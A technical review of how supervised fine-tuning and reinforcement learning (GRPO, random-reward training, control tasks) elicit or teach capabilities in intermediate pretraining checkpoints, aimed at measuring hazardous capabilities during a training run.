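General conversations are a weak basis for testing specialised abilities. *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (2025) tuned checkpoints on Anthropic-HH and found that later ones gave replies about as good as the final checkpoint's. It also found that the choice of instruction data affected the behaviour of later checkpoints more than that of earlier ones. Chat quality can stop improving while other abilities keep improving, so a developer should include some technical questions in the tuning data and test those abilities directly.

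Tool use may not require special instruction data if the model has already learned it. One model's developers included agent records in the last stage of pretraining. After tuning on the instruction set at 801, which lists no agent records, the finished base model solved 68.95% of SWE-bench Verified and 38.90% of CyberGym, a cybersecurity benchmark. A checkpoint from before such a stage might need examples of tool calls, but these could teach it the skill.

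A short recipe can also stop too soon. Cai and colleagues tuned 801 and Qwen3-30B-A3B on the same data and tested them on SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of software problems. Qwen scored zero on the first three tests, up to step 120, but reached 8.76% by step 1,922. On BFCL, which tests function calling, 801 started behind Qwen, at 31.32% against 40.04%, and finished ahead, at 48.65% against 46.26%. These are different models, but the same thing could happen between checkpoints of one run. Testing a few copies saved during tuning would show whether a low score is still rising.

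Tuning can erase abilities as well as reveal them, so a tester should compare the tuned score with the checkpoint's best prompted score and use the higher one.

For hazardous capabilities, the instruction data should contain no refusals, because someone who stole the weights would leave them out. Refusals also hide what a checkpoint knows. Suppose a checkpoint can answer 60% of the questions on a test of hazardous knowledge, and tuning teaches it to decline half of the questions at random. Its score falls to 30% although it has lost no knowledge. If later checkpoints learn to refuse more readily, the score could fall during the run while the ability grows.

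Ordinary instruction sets can teach a checkpoint to refuse hazardous questions, which lowers its hazard score. ZGCM-1's general SFT data included safety examples, which often teach refusals, and Anthropic-HH is designed to make assistants harmless as well as helpful. None of these studies measured how much refusals lower a hazard score. A developer could measure this by tuning two copies of a checkpoint, one with the refusal examples and one without, and counting how often each declines to answer.

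## What does a short reinforcement-learning run draw out?

RL needs only problems whose answers a program can check, because the model generates its own attempts instead of copying good answers as in instruction tuning. A developer can run RL on a copy of a checkpoint, with or without instruction tuning first. It usually takes far more compute than supervised fine-tuning, and it can fail completely if the checkpoint almost never solves the problems.

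### Learning from a group of attempts

Most of the studies below use a method called group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model makes several random attempts at the same problem, and a checker gives each one a reward r of 1 for a correct final answer or 0 for a wrong one. GRPO then compares each attempt with the rest of its group:

A = (r − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards.

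The update makes an attempt's tokens more likely if A is positive and less likely if it is negative. Suppose one attempt in eight succeeds. The mean is 0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.33, so A is 2.65 for the success and −0.38 for each failure. Training computes A this way for each problem in a batch, updates the model's weights, and moves to the next batch.

If all eight attempts fail, every reward equals the mean, so A is zero throughout and the problem teaches the model nothing. The same happens if all eight succeed. *Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the chance that a group of G attempts contains both outcomes, where p is the success rate:

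1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G.

For groups of eight, this works out as follows:

| Success rate | All fail | All succeed | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 92.3% | 0.0% | 7.7% |
| 5% | 66.3% | 0.0% | 33.7% |
| 20% | 16.8% | 0.0% | 83.2% |
| 50% | 0.4% | 0.4% | 99.2% |
| 95% | 0.0% | 66.3% | 33.7% |

At a 1% success rate, about 12 in 13 groups of attempts contain no successes and are wasted. The rest nearly always contain only one, which makes the update noisy, as *Learning Robust Reasoning through Guided Adversarial Self-Play* (2026) points out. If that attempt reached the right answer through a lucky mistake, the model learns the mistake.

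Wasted groups are common even for capable models. *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* (2026) logged 800 groups of four answers while training Qwen3.5-9B on GSM8K, and 69% of the groups had no effect on the weights. It recommends giving failures a negative score without subtracting the group's mean, so that a group of failures still pushes the model away from those answers. *Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026) instead supplies the beginning of a correct solution and lets the model finish it. The model trains only on the part it wrote and gets no such help in the final test.

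### RL on checkpoints from a single run

Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026), in *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, tested how early in pretraining RL starts to work. They trained a one-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens, a fifth of them mathematical, and saved checkpoints along the way. They trained copies of each checkpoint with RL alone, SFT alone, or SFT followed by RL on the same questions. The questions came from OpenMathInstruct, a set of maths problems with an average of 23 worked solutions each. SFT used one solution per problem. In RL, the model made 32 attempts at each problem and was rewarded for a correct final answer, with a small extra reward for the right format.

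After just 4 billion tokens of pretraining, direct RL raised pass@1 on GSM8K from about 2% to about 18%. From 10 billion tokens on, it did about as well as SFT followed by RL and better than SFT alone, although the model had never trained on the worked solutions. When SFT used all the solutions, SFT alone had the best pass@8 and pass@32, and SFT followed by RL had the best pass@1. Direct RL is therefore most useful to a tester who has checkable answers but few worked solutions.

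The untrained checkpoints had eight solved examples in the prompt, so an unfamiliar format probably doesn't explain most of the gain. Format can explain much of the gain in other comparisons. *Inherited, Not Invented* (2026) measured a rise from 10.8% to 91.4% on MATH-500 when RL turned the base model Qwen2.5-32B into Open-Reasoner-Zero, but it tested both models with the RL model's prompt template, under which the base model scores poorly.

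Direct RL was less effective on the harder MATH problems. It still improved the checkpoints, but it stayed behind SFT followed by RL throughout pretraining. Bansal and colleagues tried two remedies:

- They trained a model with 4 billion parameters on the same 50 billion tokens. It scored higher before and after RL, but RL did not add more than it had to the smaller model.
- They trained another one-billion-parameter model with 10 billion extra tokens of mathematics and reasoning text. RL then added much more, and direct RL matched SFT.

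They conclude that targeted data matters more for RL than model size does. This is plausible, but the comparison was fairly narrow, with one larger model and one extra dataset. Over a billion of the extra tokens were solutions to MATH-style problems, so the model had in effect already trained on the kind of problem used to test it.

RL also did less damage than SFT to other abilities. On six benchmarks outside mathematics, SFT lowered scores by an average of 4 to 8 percentage points, while direct RL left them almost unchanged. This helps a tester who wants to use the same copy for several tests. But RL on mathematics also brought out little that helped on those benchmarks, so a test of cyber or laboratory skill would probably need its own practice problems.

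### Why this was not a cheap test

Bansal and colleagues trained until the scores stopped rising, to see how well each method works with enough compute. RL took several days, as pretraining did, while SFT took a few hours. Ten passes over the roughly 80,000 problems in the GSM8K-style set, with 32 attempts each, would be 25.6 million attempts. If an attempt averaged 200 tokens, the model would write about 5 billion tokens, more than the earliest checkpoint had read in pretraining. The 18% score therefore shows what the checkpoint could reach with long training, which a quick probe would not reveal.

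The second limitation is that the headline curves leave out failed runs. For checkpoints between 4 and 10 billion tokens, some random seeds produced no improvement. At 4 billion tokens, a good seed and a bad one had almost the same training reward, but on held-out problems the bad seed reached a reward of only 10%, all of it for correct formatting. Its GSM8K pass@1 barely rose and its pass@32 fell.

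Choosing the best seed is reasonable for estimating what an attacker could achieve, since an attacker could also try several times. A tester with compute for only one run might easily get a bad seed and conclude that the ability is absent. The curves don't show how many seeds failed, which would be useful to know. The problem disappeared by 10 billion tokens.

Bansal and colleagues compared groups of five and 64 attempts per problem. Both reached similar final scores, but groups of five generally needed less compute. The formula above suggests why. At a 1% success rate, 47% of groups of 64 are mixed, compared with only 5% of groups of five, but the same compute produces almost 13 times as many groups of five, so they yield somewhat more mixed groups overall.

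### How short can a useful run be?

A model that already succeeds fairly often may need little RL. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained the finished base model Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 7,500 problems, with eight attempts at each problem per pass. With one RL method, pass@1 on MATH-500 rose from 64.5% to 74.0% after five passes and to 76.5% after 20. A quarter of the training thus produced about four fifths of the gain, and the proportion was similar on two other mathematics benchmarks. Those five passes used about 300,000 attempts, a small fraction of the number in *RL Excursions*.

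Some runs are too short to produce a measurable gain. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* describes 20 steps of GRPO on two models that had already had full SFT. The weaker model's pass@1 on SWE-bench Verified went from 61.2% to 60.4%, and the stronger one also stayed close to its starting score. The paper says that 20 steps is too few to measure a gain from RL. A developer who saw a flat result like this at a checkpoint would learn little about the checkpoint.

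Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, studied how the gain grows with compute. They trained small models on records of chess games, gave them SFT on lines of play, and then used RL on chess puzzles. Before the scores began to level off, they roughly followed

score = R + B × log₁₀(C / C₀),

where C is the compute spent on RL, C₀ is a fixed reference amount and R is the score at that amount. Each tenfold increase in compute adds B points. Models with more pretraining had a larger B.

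This matters when a tester uses the same short run at every checkpoint. Suppose B is 4 points for an early checkpoint and 8 for a late one. A run with a hundredth of the full compute would fall 8 points short on the early checkpoint and 16 on the late one, so the short runs would show 8 points less progress between the checkpoints than the full runs.

Pretraining loss predicted chess scores more closely after RL than after SFT alone, with an absolute rank correlation of up to 0.99 after RL. RL may therefore remove some of the differences in how well a fixed SFT recipe suits each checkpoint. RL brought only limited gains when started from weakly pretrained checkpoints.

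Shen and colleagues then repeated the experiment on mathematics, using 14 checkpoints of a one-billion-parameter model, taken between 10 and 200 billion tokens into training. Each checkpoint went through a 5-billion-token cooldown, one pass of SFT and then RL, and the same pattern appeared. This is a good template for a test that combines the methods in the previous sections, but it took a lot of compute. The 14 cooldowns alone used 70 billion tokens, about a third as many as the main run. Even for a chess model with only 50 million parameters, 2,000 steps of RL took about 160 GPU-hours.

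### Does RL only make existing successes more frequent?

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared base models with their RL-trained versions, with different numbers of attempts per problem. The RL models did better with one attempt, but the base models matched or beat them when both had many. This suggests that RL increases how often a model finds solutions it could already find occasionally. The opposing view is that RL expands the set of problems a model can solve.

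Chen and colleagues found the same pattern after training with GRPO. The table gives their results in per cent.

| Model | MATH-500, pass@1 | pass@8 | pass@256 | AIME 2025, pass@1 | pass@8 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 64.5 | 88.2 | 96.2 | 7.4 | 20.9 | 53.3 |
| After GRPO | 77.5 | 86.6 | 93.0 | 10.8 | 22.6 | 46.7 |

On MATH-500, the base model was ahead by the eighth attempt. (The drop at pass@256 on AIME amounts to only two of the 30 problems.)

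But Chen and colleagues deny that this shows RL teaches nothing new. They found that some problems the base model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable during training. More problems stopped being solvable, so the total fell. They attribute the losses to continued training on problems the model can already solve. If it succeeds once in eight attempts, pass@256 is already close to 100%, and more practice can only narrow the range of solutions it tries. When they trained only on problems with no success in eight attempts, penalising the failures, pass@256 rose above the base model's on the harder benchmarks.

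However, some of the apparently new abilities could be ones the model already had but rarely showed. A problem that a model solves once in 1,000 attempts will show no success in 256 attempts 77% of the time, so it can look "unsolvable" when it isn't.

The internal evidence is also open to both readings. In *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, Bangera and Gupta (2026) tested how well a simple classifier could detect planted reasoning errors from the model's internal state at 13 checkpoints of an RL run. The classifier's accuracy hardly changed, which they take as support for sharpening. However, pass@256 rose from 94.5% to 96.9% over the same run, a small expansion by the usual measure.

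### What early checkpoints add to the dispute

Bansal and colleagues found both patterns starting from the same pretraining checkpoint. When RL followed SFT, it raised pass@1 but slightly lowered pass@32. When they applied RL directly to the checkpoint, both metrics rose substantially. They suggest that sharpening happens because the model has already trained on solutions to the same questions during SFT, so RL mainly refines what the model has learned.

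This is good evidence that the order of training matters, but pass@32 allows too few attempts to show that direct RL taught new abilities. If a checkpoint solved each problem on 2% of attempts and RL raised this to 18%, pass@32 would rise from 48% to almost 100%, even though the model could already solve every problem. Pass@256 would have been 99% before RL. Repeating the comparison with several hundred attempts per problem would be a much stronger test.

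Chess has a limited number of legal moves, which let Shen and colleagues examine RL's effects more closely. On easy puzzles, RL mostly strengthened correct moves that the model already favoured. On hard ones, it sometimes lifted a correct move with a probability below 5% into the model's top three, and sometimes strengthened a wrong move that the model already favoured. The same run can therefore reveal an ability on one problem and hide it on another. These results don't show that RL creates abilities from nothing, because a model that gives a move a 4% probability can already choose it occasionally.

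### A controlled study of what RL needs

In most studies nobody knows exactly what the base model was trained on. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, avoided this problem by generating all the training text themselves. They trained models with 100 million parameters on arithmetic word problems that took 2 to 10 operations to solve. They counted a solution as correct only if every step was right, to exclude correct answers reached by luck.

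They then ran RL on problems of different lengths. On problems with 2 to 10 operations, RL raised pass@1 but not pass@128, as the sharpening view predicts. But RL on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the base model occasionally solved, raised pass@128 both in that range and on problems with 15 to 20 operations, which the base model almost never solved. RL worked best when problems were hard for the base model but it still solved some of them.

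These results resolve much of the dispute. Standard mathematics benchmarks resemble text that finished base models have seen many times, so RL mostly makes these models more reliable at what they can already do. An early checkpoint has more left to learn, but RL can teach it a task only if the checkpoint sometimes succeeds at it.

*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that sharpening each step can also produce expansion on whole problems, because errors accumulate over many steps. Suppose a model can already do each of a problem's 20 steps, but gets each one right only 70% of the time. The whole problem is then practically out of reach, since the model finishes it 0.08% of the time and pass@256 is about 18%. At 90% per step, it finishes 12% of the time and pass@256 is almost 100%.

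Zhang, Neubig and Yue also varied how much of the pretraining text used a particular setting, such as a school instead of a zoo. The text for this setting contained only two-operation problems. RL on longer problems in that setting failed when the two-operation problems made up 0.1% of the pretraining text or less, but at 1% it succeeded even on problems with 20 operations. If large models behave similarly, a small amount of basic material could be enough for RL to build on, and a checkpoint from before that material was added to the pretraining mixture could give a misleadingly low result.

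A final experiment divided a fixed amount of compute between mid-training on problems with 11 to 14 operations and RL. Combining the two beat RL alone by 10.8% on the hardest problems. A developer who applies RL to a checkpoint from before mid-training may therefore underestimate what someone could build from it with the same compute.

These results come from small models and artificial arithmetic, so they don't establish the 1% threshold as a general rule. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) gives checkpoints random rewards to investigate a separate question, whether the training reveals an ability or teaches it.

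### Why agent tasks are harder

An agent may have to issue dozens of correct commands before it receives any reward. GRPO gets no learning signal from a problem when all attempts fail or all succeed, and the ASAP tests of base models on SWE-bench Verified show how often this would happen. With SWE-agent, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base failed all eight attempts on about 76% of the problems. The much stronger Qwen3.5-35B-A3B-Base failed all eight on 44% and solved all eight on 13%, which leaves 43% with mixed results. Most checkpoints from the middle of a run would probably do worse.

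GRPO gives the same credit to every token the model wrote in an attempt. A successful 30-step attempt may include ten pointless searches, which the update makes more likely along with the repair, while a failed attempt may include an excellent diagnosis, which the update makes less likely. These errors average out over enough attempts, but a short run has few.

Many failures also have little to do with the skill being tested. *SpatialCLI* (2026) lists malformed tool calls, invalid arguments, needless repetition and ignored results as common problems when RL starts without preparation. *SynPlanResearch-R1* (2026) reports that 10% to 15% of its research agent's attempts ended without a valid answer because they hit a limit on length or turns. In *ParaVT* (2026), which trains a model to examine videos with tools, trial runs of RL without SFT produced output that the software could not read,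 and the learning signal collapsed. That model had already been instruction-tuned, so a raw checkpoint could easily do worse.

The usual remedy is a cold start, a short round of SFT on records of successful tool use. Since those records can teach skills, a developer should also report the score after the cold start alone.

Running the environments adds further time and expense. Checking a mathematics answer takes a fraction of a second, but a software task needs its own isolated computer, and the model has to wait for each command to finish. Fifty training steps with 64 tasks per step and eight attempts per task would produce 25,600 attempts, which at ten minutes each would take over 4,000 hours of environment time. Running hundreds of environments at once would shorten the wait but not reduce the computing bill.

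### RL with tools on base models

Some evidence suggests that RL can teach finished base models to use simple tools without worked examples. *Agent RL Scaling Law* (2025) gave base models a Python interpreter and rewarded only correct answers to mathematics problems. The models learned to write and run code, but most of the successful solutions that used code ran it only once. *Tool-R0* (2026) had models generate their own tool-calling tasks and learn from them. Afterward, a 0.5-billion-parameter model averaged 30.57% accuracy, higher than the 1.5-billion-parameter model without this training. These tasks are much shorter than repairing a software project.

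There is very little evidence about checkpoints from the middle of a run, and no published study seems to have applied RL with tools to a series of them. Agentic RL may well elicit more from later checkpoints, because some developers leave agent training until late in the run. For example, *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes a model trained on about 18 trillion tokens, of which only the last 280 billion formed a stage for reasoning and agentic interaction. This is a conjecture, and it is unknown how early in a run such RL begins to work.

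By choosing the tasks carefully, a developer could find out at moderate cost what a short RL run draws out. They could run ASAP eight times per task on a separate set of training tasks and keep the tasks that the checkpoint solves at least once but not every time. If too few remain, they could start some attempts from a partly finished task, as in *Max Out GRPO Signal*, and test the trained copy without that help. They should run at least two seeds and compare the results with a copy that had only the cold start. If no seed improves on that copy, the developer has learned only that this amount of RL was not enough.

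## Does training a checkpoint reveal an ability or teach it?

If a checkpoint fails a test and a fine-tuned copy of it passes, the checkpoint may have had the ability all along, or the fine-tuning data may have taught it. The extreme cases are easy to tell apart. Ten examples of how to format an answer can't teach a model organic chemistry, while 100,000 worked chemistry problems might. Most tuning recipes fall between these extremes.

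### An older version of the problem

Researchers who study the internal states of language models ran into the same difficulty earlier. They often train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict a property such as a word's part of speech from those states. A probe may do well because the states already encode grammar, or because the probe learned grammar from its own training examples.

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed checking probes with a control task. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag and trained the same kind of probe to predict it. Random tags have nothing to do with grammar, so the probe can succeed only by memorising each word's tag. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

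On the language model ELMo, a probe with a hidden layer labelled parts of speech with 97.3% accuracy, but it also scored 92.8% on the random tags, so its selectivity was only 4.5 points. A simpler linear probe scored 97.2% on parts of speech and 71.2% on the random tags, a selectivity of 26 points. The linear probe's success is therefore much better evidence about ELMo, although both probes labelled parts of speech about equally well.

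*Probing via Prompting* (2022) objects that the control task doesn't completely isolate the probe's contribution. Accuracy on the random tags dropped substantially when a random model replaced the trained language model, so the trained model's internal states also contributed to performance on the control task.

Fine-tuning a whole language model is more likely to teach it the ability than training a probe is, because the model has far more room to learn a task. Testing on new questions rules out memorised answers, but not a general method learned from the tuning data. As a control, a developer could tune a much earlier checkpoint on the same data. If the earlier checkpoint scores nearly as well, the model probably learned most of the ability from the tuning data. Sun and Dredze did not see this in their experiments, where the same tuning helped late checkpoints much more than early ones.

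### Fine-tuning makes abilities appear earlier

On some tests, models score no better than chance until they reach a certain strength, and then their scores start to climb, a pattern called emergence. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (Snell, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) investigated whether fine-tuning weak models could predict where the climb would begin.

The checkpoints came from OpenLLaMA, an open model with versions of 3, 7 and 13 billion weights. The four tests were MMLU, the mathematics set GSM8K, CommonsenseQA (everyday multiple-choice questions) and CoLA (judging whether a sentence is grammatical). With few-shot prompting, the 3-billion-weight checkpoints all scored at or near chance, while the larger models rose above it during training.

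Snell and colleagues measured a checkpoint's strength by its pretraining loss L, which falls as the model gets better at predicting text. They described the score on a test as flat at first and then rising in a straight line:

score = A × max(E − L, 0) + B.

B is the score at chance, A is the slope of the rise, and E is the loss at which the rise begins. Stronger models have lower losses, so a higher E means that weaker checkpoints already show the ability.

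Fine-tuning on a task raised E, and tuning on more examples raised it further. Models of different sizes behaved alike when they had the same loss. This let the team use checkpoints from one small model's run in place of a whole family of models. They found that E followed

E(D) = k × log(D)^α + C,

where D is the number of fine-tuning examples and k, α and C are constants that they fitted for each task. Take k = 0.01, α = 2 and C = 1.75, with natural logarithms. These are made-up values, but they show how the law works:

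| Examples, D | Loss at which the ability appears, E |
|---|---|
| 819 | 2.20 |
| 148 | 2.00 |
| 48 | 1.90 |
| 6 | 1.78 |

A checkpoint with a loss of 2.20 needs about 800 examples before it starts to beat chance, and one with a loss of 2.00 needs about 150. A tester whose strongest checkpoint has a loss of 1.80 can measure the first three rows because some checkpoints are already past those points. The tester has to extrapolate to get the last row. Snell and colleagues set D to the number of examples in a few-shot prompt, so the last row is a forecast of when prompting alone will start to work.

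### How good were the forecasts?

The team fitted the law to the 3-billion-weight checkpoints and checked it against the larger models. They counted a forecast as successful if it came within 0.1 nats of the true value. Loss is measured in nats, and a fall of 0.1 means the model gives the correct next token about 10% more probability. All four forecasts succeeded, with errors between 0.003 and 0.064.

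They then left the later checkpoints out of the fit to test how far ahead the method could predict. On MMLU and GSM8K, it could forecast an ability that appeared at 4.3 and 3.9 times the training compute of the strongest checkpoint in the fit, respectively. On CoLA and CommonsenseQA, it could forecast only 2.3 and 1.9 times ahead.

For a model of fixed size, compute grows in proportion to the number of training tokens. Forecasting to four times the current compute would therefore mean predicting the end of a run from its first quarter, which would be very useful to a developer.

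But the fits were fragile. Leaving out the last checkpoint raised the error on CommonsenseQA from 0.003 to 0.985 nats. The team had drawn two random samples of the tuning data at each size. On the same test, the error was 1.557 using only one of them and 0.035 using only the other. The method's uncertainty estimates did not reveal these failures, because they put almost all the probability far from the true value. A developer making a real forecast has no larger models to check it against, so they couldn't easily tell a good fit from a bad one.

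The choice of tests is also a limitation, because all four have short answers and models passed the point of emergence on them long ago. MMLU has no proper training set, so the team tuned on its test questions and tested on its validation questions. This split is legitimate, but it made the tuning questions as similar to the test as they could be. The team also tried a harder coding benchmark, APPS, on which every Llama 2 model scored close to zero. They forecast that the ability would appear at about 325 billion weights (range 250 to 500 billion), but no Llama 2 model is large enough to test the forecast. They also warn that tuning on a single task may work less well for agents, which have to combine many skills.

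A law fitted during the stable phase might also fail once mid-training begins, because the training data changes and the relation between loss and ability depends on that data. Snell and colleagues compared two versions of OpenLLaMA trained on different text, measuring the loss of both on a third set of text. The second version rose above chance at a higher loss than the first.

The study leaves open whether fine-tuning reveals abilities or speeds up their development, though both probably happened. In one experiment that favours revealing, the team restricted tuning to a very simple change in each weight matrix. This left much less room for new knowledge, yet the ability still appeared about as early as with full fine-tuning. Training a short artificial prompt while leaving the weights unchanged had almost no effect. But the ability kept appearing earlier as the data grew, whereas a few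 dozen examples might be enough if tuning only had to show the model what the task was.

### Giving every model the same practice

Models also differ in how much of their earlier training resembled the test. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) compared 56 base models with 70 million to 70 billion weights. For the same pretraining compute, models trained after November 2023 scored about 7 points higher on MMLU and 19 points higher on GSM8K than older ones. Around that time, developers had begun adding instructions and question-and-answer text to pretraining data.

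The team then fine-tuned every model on the same practice material. For MMLU, this was about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks, and for GSM8K, it was about 600,000 mathematics problems. The older models improved much more, and the gap between the groups shrank to half a point on both tests.

To check this explanation, they gave the practice only to copies of the older models, which produced gaps of 8.6 and 22.3 points over the originals. When they trained both groups on the task, the gaps nearly vanished. Newer models also had no clear lead on ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag when scored by the probability of full answers, but had a large lead when the same questions listed lettered options. The newer models seem to have been better at the multiple-choice format rather than at the questions themselves.

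As models received more practice, emergence also faded, and the sudden rise above chance became a steady improvement that began in much smaller models. This fits what Snell and colleagues found. It also makes a jump in a checkpoint's score harder to interpret, because the jump may show only that the pretraining mixture has started to include text that resembles the test.

Giving every model the same practice makes the comparison fairer, but it doesn't show whether training revealed an ability or taught it. A weak model may well have learned some mathematics from 600,000 problems. The result does show that the older models' weights were about as good a starting point as the newer models' weights.

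Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, extended the idea to 61 models and 24 benchmarks. They fine-tuned each model separately for each benchmark. On average, two benchmarks ranked about 76% of model pairs in the same order before tuning and about 88% after. Base models' ability to predict text before tuning also predicted their scores after it. This suggests that the rankings reflect something already in the weights, since the tuning data can't have influenced the earlier measurement.

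Those results may be somewhat too favorable. The team dropped six benchmarks because of anomalies, such as more than a fifth of the models failing to improve with tuning. Nearly all the remaining benchmarks were multiple-choice tests, and no model had more than 14 billion parameters.

*Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) points out that scores after tuning still depend on the tuning data, and that in specialised fields such as clinical decision-making, someone would have to pay experts to write that data. The paper proposes using RL instead, which needs no separate training set.

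### Rewarding answers at random

Ordinary RL doesn't settle the question either, because the model can learn from the rewards which of its attempts were right. *Probe with Participation Trophies* removes that information by using a coin flip to decide whether to reward each attempt. Earlier researchers had noticed that random rewards could raise a model's mathematics scores. Some attributed this to test questions in the training data, but the paper found similar gains on newly generated problems.

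The study uses this kind of training to investigate what it calls reachability, the best expected score that a checkpoint can attain under a stated family of training procedures and a stated budget. In symbols,

Reach_B(w) = the highest value of E[J(A_B(w))] over all allowed procedures A,

where w is the checkpoint's weights, A_B(w) is the model that procedure A produces within budget B, J is its test score, and E[·] is the average over the randomness in training. A checkpoint therefore has no single reachability. If the rules allow more data or a longer run, the value can go up.

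Random rewards carry no information about correct answers, so the answers can't influence the training. If two training runs had the same coin flips and the same random choices of text, but one had the correct answer key on file and the other had a scrambled one, they would make the same updates and produce the same model, because neither run uses its key.

Random rewards can still change the model. Suppose coin flips reward the first and third of four attempts at a problem. GRPO then makes those two attempts more likely and the other two less likely. The opposite result is equally probable and would push the weights the opposite way, so the updates cancel out on average. But a single run drifts, in a direction that depends on the kinds of answers the model already gives. If some of them use a good method, chance can make that method dominant or suppress it.

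The prompts still contain information, since they tell the model to solve the problem, show its reasoning and put the answer in a set format. In one experiment, the team replaced the problems with random tokens and kept the instruction. Four of 32 runs improved by more than ten points, and the best rose from about 20% to 68.5%. Without the instruction, no run improved by that much. The four successful runs had no problems from which to learn arithmetic. However, the average score with the instruction fell to 17.5%, so the typical run lowered the score somewhat.

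### Three regimes across OLMo-2 checkpoints

The team took 37 checkpoints of the open model OLMo-2-7B and trained copies of each for 500 steps, four with correct rewards and eight with random ones. They then tested the copies on 200 arithmetic word problems generated from templates. The table gives average final scores in per cent, with the best run in brackets.

| Checkpoint | Before RL | Correct rewards | Random rewards |
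|---|---|---|---|
| 34 billion tokens | 0.5 | 0.9 (2.0) | 1.0 (2.0) |
| 462 billion | 3.5 | 5.3 (8.5) | 3.0 (4.5) |
| 839 billion | 3.5 | 31.1 (55.0) | 3.0 (4.0) |
| 3.9 trillion, end of pretraining | 2.5 | 82.0 (90.5) | 6.8 (13.0) |
| 5 billion into mid-training | 13.5 | 99.4 (100) | 40.3 (77.5) |
| 50 billion into mid-training | 20.5 | 99.4 (100) | 13.8 (23.5) |

The study calls the earliest checkpoints dormant because neither correct nor random rewards help them. Later pretraining checkpoints are receptive, meaning that only correct rewards help. The study calls the model autodidactic, or self-taught, once random rewards can also produce large gains, which first happened in mid-training.

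The checkpoints at 462 and 839 billion tokens both scored 3.5% before training, so an ordinary test would have shown no progress between them. After training with correct rewards, their best runs reached 8.5% and 55%, respectively.

How early correct rewards helped depended on the task. On questions about invented people and cities, whose answers the model had to find in the prompt, they already brought the 462-billion-token checkpoint to 97.5%. On short Python problems, they had little effect until mid-training. A checkpoint can learn one skill from this training before it can learn another, so results on arithmetic are a poor guide to results on other tasks.

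### Average runs and best runs

The definition of reachability uses an expected score, but several of the study's headline figures, including 8.5% and 55%, are the best of several runs. A maximum tends to rise with the number of runs, and the study used twice as many runs with random rewards as with correct ones. The averages for those two checkpoints were 5.3% and 31.1%, which shrinks the gap from 46.5 points to a still large 25.9. The later checkpoint did better with all four seeds, but four pairs are too few for statistical significance. Progress was also uneven, as the checkpoint at 1.47 trillion tokens averaged 17%, well below the one at 839 billion.

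The choice between averages and maxima matters much more for the autodidactic regime. Random rewards raised the average score by more than ten points at only three of the 12 mid-training checkpoints and lowered it at four, including the last. By the study's definitions, which use average gains, the model was receptive again by the end of mid-training. The evidence for the change from dormant to receptive is much stronger, since that change appears as a large rise in the averages.

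A best score is still meaningful for someone who can train several copies and keep the best one. Training eight copies and keeping the one that does best on a validation set is itself a training procedure, with its own expected score and eight times the budget. But choosing the winner requires correct answers, so the procedure no longer excludes them. According to the study, choosing among eight runs can pass on at most three bits of information about the answers, though one bit is enough to pick a good run over a ruined one.

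### Other explanations for the gains

Some of the improvement came from the way the study scored answers. If the scorer found no clearly marked answer, it took the last number in the response. Base models often answer a question and then make up another one, so the last number could belong to the wrong problem. When the team cut off the output before the made-up question, the final pretraining checkpoint's score rose from 2.5% to 41.5% without any further training. Around half of its 80-point gain from correct rewards may therefore have come from learning to stop after answering. The two checkpoints that scored 3.5% might also have scored differently under a better scorer, and testers could then have seen the progress without RL.

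The results also depend on how strictly answers are scored. In mid-training, 15 of the 96 runs with random rewards ended at 50% or higher under the lenient scorer. When the scorer required the answer on its own line in the requested format, none of those 15 reached 50%, and 11 of them scored zero. The models gave correct numbers but ignored part of the instruction. The lenient score seems better for a hazard test, where the correct number matters more than the format, but neither score cleanly measures mathematical ability.

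OLMo-2's training data and learning-rate schedule both changed when the third regime began. The mid-training mixture included school mathematics problems similar to the test. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues' results suggest that training on such problems could by itself make a model much easier to improve. The later checkpoints may therefore have been easier to improve because they had recently been trained on the same kind of problem.

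One experiment shows that the starting weights matter. The team trained the last pretraining checkpoint and the first mid-training checkpoint on the same two sets of answers, with the same random rewards. The mid-training checkpoint gained an average of 4.5 points with one set and 13.7 with the other, while the pretraining checkpoint gained 0.6 and 2.9. But only one of the six planned comparisons remained significant after correction for multiple tests. It showed that the later checkpoint's score changed more, in either direction, not that it improved more often.

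A large gain from random rewards is good evidence that most of the ability was already present, since random rewards carry no information about which answers are right. It doesn't prove that the checkpoint contained a complete method, because the model could still learn from the prompts and its own answers. If random rewards fail to raise the score, that shows very little about whether the ability was present. At the last mid-training checkpoint, random rewards lowered the average score, while correct rewards took the same weights to 99.4%.

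### When the distinction matters

Someone who steals a checkpoint to use it won't care whether fine-tuning revealed a skill or taught it. For estimating what a well-resourced actor could obtain, the score after training is the right one to report, along with what the training required. A skill that appears after 150 ordinary examples is available to almost anyone with the weights, but if it appears only after training on thousands of expert records that few people have, the data is an obstacle.

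Forecasting what the finished model will be able to do depends more on where the skill came from. If training on unrelated examples brought out the skill, almost any competent post-training will probably do the same, and the developer should expect the finished model to have it. If the test's own tuning data taught the skill, the finished model may lack it unless post-training includes similar data.

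Training that teaches too much can also hide differences between checkpoints. In the OLMo-2 study, training with correct rewards brought the checkpoints at 5 billion and 50 billion tokens of mid-training to the same average of 99.4%, so we can't tell from this result whether the 45 billion tokens between them added anything. A shorter run or harder problems might make that clear.

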